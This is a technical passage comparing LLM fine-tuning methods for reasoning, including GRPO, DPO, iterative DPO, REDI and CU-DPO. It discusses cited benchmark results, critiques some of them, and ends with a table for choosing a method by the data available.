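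Scores that give partial credit can make a group of wrong attempts useful, because the rewards then differ. But dividing by σ removes the size of the difference. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.01 has as much influence as a difference of 1. Whitfill and Slocum's result about multiplying rewards implies that dividing by a different number for each problem can also change which model is best. Developers with graded scores can leave out the division, as Li and colleagues do in their version.

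### Are two attempts enough, and is GRPO just DPO?

Suppose GRPO samples two attempts at each problem and checks their answers. If both attempts are right or both are wrong, the pair has no effect on training. Otherwise, the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one gets −1, much like a preference pair. In *It Takes Two* (2025), Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO with two attempts resembles DPO and can match GRPO with sixteen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes their result and adds that using two attempts fails on hard problems.

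If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, two attempts give different results 18% of the time, and sixteen attempts give mixed results 81% of the time. Sixteen attempts could instead cover eight such problems with two attempts each, which would give 1.4 useful pairs on average. Small groups can therefore use the same computation well when there are plenty of problems, but they are a poor choice when developers have only a few hard problems and need to learn something from each.

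GRPO and DPO are the same method in one sense. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 0 and 1 and no clipping, both gradients are positively weighted sums of the same differences between a right and a wrong attempt, so each pair pushes the model in the same direction under both methods.

Gaikwad requires that the weight of a pair not depend on other attempts, and proves that GRPO does not meet this requirement. His example uses four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the first two differ by 2.0 when the group contains only those two, but by 0.91 when it contains all four. In DPO, the margin between two responses never depends on a third.

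The two proofs are compatible, and the counterexample can't occur with groups of two and rewards of 0 and 1, because every mixed pair then has the same reward gap. Even in that case, DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the model learns it, while GRPO gives each new mixed pair the full advantage. GRPO also samples new attempts throughout training. DPO comes close to this only when developers make new pairs after every round.

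### Repeated DPO against reinforcement learning

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, compared DPO with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, paired right attempts with wrong ones, and trained with DPO for six rounds. They sampled more randomly in the later rounds to keep the attempts varied. The reinforcement learning runs, SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR, started from the same model and used the same problems.

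| Training | Average of five tests | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | – |
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2% | 4 A800 processors for about a day |
| PURE-VR | 47.7% | 8 A100 processors for a day |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8% | 32 H100 processors for 1.5 days |

The differences in accuracy are too small to matter. SimpleRL-Zero's lead on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 questions, is only two questions, and without that lead DPO would have the higher average. DPO used much less computation than SimpleRL-Zero and about half as much as PURE-VR. However, Tu and colleagues warn that DPO explores too little to keep improving a model over long training. The experiment therefore supports repeated DPO more for short runs on a small budget than for training at the scale of a leading laboratory.

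The same study compared DPO with imitation (SFT) on Qwen2.5-7B, and the source of the solutions mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. The model initially averaged 56.7% on four tests. SFT on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, with solutions that DeepSeek-V3 had restructured into clear steps, lowered the average to 45.7%, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the two datasets. SFT on responses that DeepSeek-V3 had generated itself gave 62.5%, and one round of DPO on Qwen's own right and wrong attempts gave 63.0%.

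Choosing the pairs with trained reward models instead of an answer check gave between 62.2% and 64.0%, so the reward models' scores added little. The gain depended heavily on the starting model. The same round of DPO with an answer check raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 25.4% to 25.7%.

Whether reinforcement learning outperforms SFT can also depend on how many attempts the model gets per question. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO solved 40.8% at the first attempt and SFT 36.0%. With 256 attempts per question, SFT solved 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%. Reinforcement learning seems preferable when users see a single answer, while SFT may be the better basis for a system that samples many solutions and checks them.

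Reinforcement learning isn't always worth the extra compute. *R3* (2025) trained models to judge responses, and reinforcement learning took about 112 processor hours, compared with 8 for SFT, for modest gains. Splitting the data evenly between the two methods gave about the same result as using all of it for SFT.

### Using a teacher's wrong answers

Developers who generate reference solutions with a stronger model often discard the wrong ones. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, kept them. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT on 78,000 correct traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, and then on 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect traces. Their loss, called REDI, is

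$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = -\frac{\log p(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log p(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

With α = 0, this is SFT on the correct trace. With α = 1, training pushes the correct trace's likelihood up and the incorrect trace's likelihood down equally hard. This can make both traces much less likely and ruin the model, because the push doesn't fade as the gap between the two likelihoods grows and nothing keeps the model close to a reference model. The researchers set α to 0.8, which prevented this even at a high learning rate.

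| Second stage | Average of five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| DPO | 47.2% |
| SimPO | 47.2% |
| REDI with α = 1 | 47.7% |
| REDI with α = 0.8 | 48.3% |

REDI's lead over DPO is about two standard errors, but the researchers tuned the methods on MATH-500, one of the five tests, and reported the best checkpoint of each run. The second stage also looks better than it is because the starting model had been trained for only three passes over the correct traces. Two more passes of plain SFT raised the average to 45.8%, achieving most of the improvement that DPO did. Applying REDI after those five passes still raised the average to 49.5%, which is better evidence that the model learned something from the wrong traces.

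DPO did best here with β = 0.001, a hundredth of the usual default. It peaked at 82.3% on MATH-500, compared with 81.2% for β = 0.01, after the researchers tuned the learning rate for each. This fits the earlier calculation that a β suited to short chat answers restricts long traces too much. However, DPO with β = 0.001 collapsed when the learning rate was too high.

### Adding scores to DPO

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, or CU-DPO, uses scores to decide which traces to pair and how strongly to prefer one. The method has two stages:

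1. Prompt the model to solve each problem with eight strategies, such as working backwards, and have a model judge score the traces from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. Pair the best trace with each of the other seven.
2. Have the model repair its low-scoring traces without changing strategy, and pair mostly repaired traces with their originals.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the score difference into a preference probability, so a trace that scores 0.8 should beat one that scores 0.3 about 62% of the time. The largest possible difference, 1, gives a probability of only 73%, which avoids the near-certain preferences that cause problems for DPO.

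The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1 8B on increasing shares of the second-stage data and measured its win rate on held-out comparisons:

| Share of the data | DPO with plain labels | CU-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.8% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 56.4% | 58.9% |

Two other models showed the same crossover. Plain labels were slightly better with little data, perhaps because learning from fine differences in score takes more examples. On HumanEval, a programming test, DeepSeek-R1 8B scored 74.3% before training, 76.1% after plain DPO and 79.2% after CU-DPO. The difference between the two methods is about five of the test's 164 problems. On a test of causal reasoning, the scores were 78.4%, 80.1% and 83.3%, in the same order.

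These gains don't isolate the value of scores, since CU-DPO also changes the strategies, the pairs and the order of training. The paper's theoretical argument is weaker still. It relies on an estimate that scores are about 24 times as efficient as comparisons when there are eight traces per problem. That would mean 192 comparisons per problem, but 17 are enough to sort eight traces.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

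Developers can combine methods. *Olmo 3* reports that 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning consistently gave its 7-billion-parameter model better results after SFT and DPO than after SFT alone. The developers suggest that DPO increases the number of problems the model can solve in several attempts, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve them in one. That fits how GRPO works, since a problem needs at least one correct attempt to have any effect. However, the developers selected the problems separately for each starting model, so the two runs didn't train on exactly the same data.

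Later recipes differ on whether to use DPO before reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose training also puts DPO first. Its first two reinforcement learning runs eventually collapsed, and the developers went back to earlier checkpoints. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. The Mellum 2 developers could check every answer with a program and wanted to avoid the noise of a reward model. Neither paper shows how its model would have done with the other recipe.

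A better SFT stage might provide some of the same benefit as DPO. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects SFT for the mismatch between the texts a model imitates and those it will later write. After reinforcement learning with DAPO on logic puzzles, a model initially trained with the corrected SFT scored 18 points higher on the first attempt than one initially trained with ordinary SFT. Olmo 3's result therefore shows that DPO improved that particular SFT model, but DPO could have added less after a different SFT stage.

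### Choosing by what is available

Comparisons are most useful when no more exact signal is available, or when exact scores contain noise that comparing traces can cancel out. The table assumes that the model already solves some of the problems.

| Available | What to try first | When to change course |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | SFT, then DPO or reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, with the solutions' final answers as the check | If SFT lowers accuracy, use only the final answers or get solutions from a stronger model |
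| Reference answers | Repeated rounds of DPO on a small budget; GRPO when the budget allows constant sampling | If most groups are all wrong, add easier problems or worked solutions, or have a judge rank the failures |
| Scores, with many scored traces per problem | A reward model trained on differences within each problem | If the traces for a problem hardly differ, or the reward model must compare partial solutions, use absolute scores too |
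| Scores, with few scored traces per problem | DPO on pairs with clearly different scores, and a trial of absolute against difference regression if a reward model is needed | If a few problems matter far more than the rest, use the size of the scores as well as their order |
| Only comparisons | DPO, with a check that the chosen traces don't become less likely | If the model must trade some problems off against others, collect a few scores |
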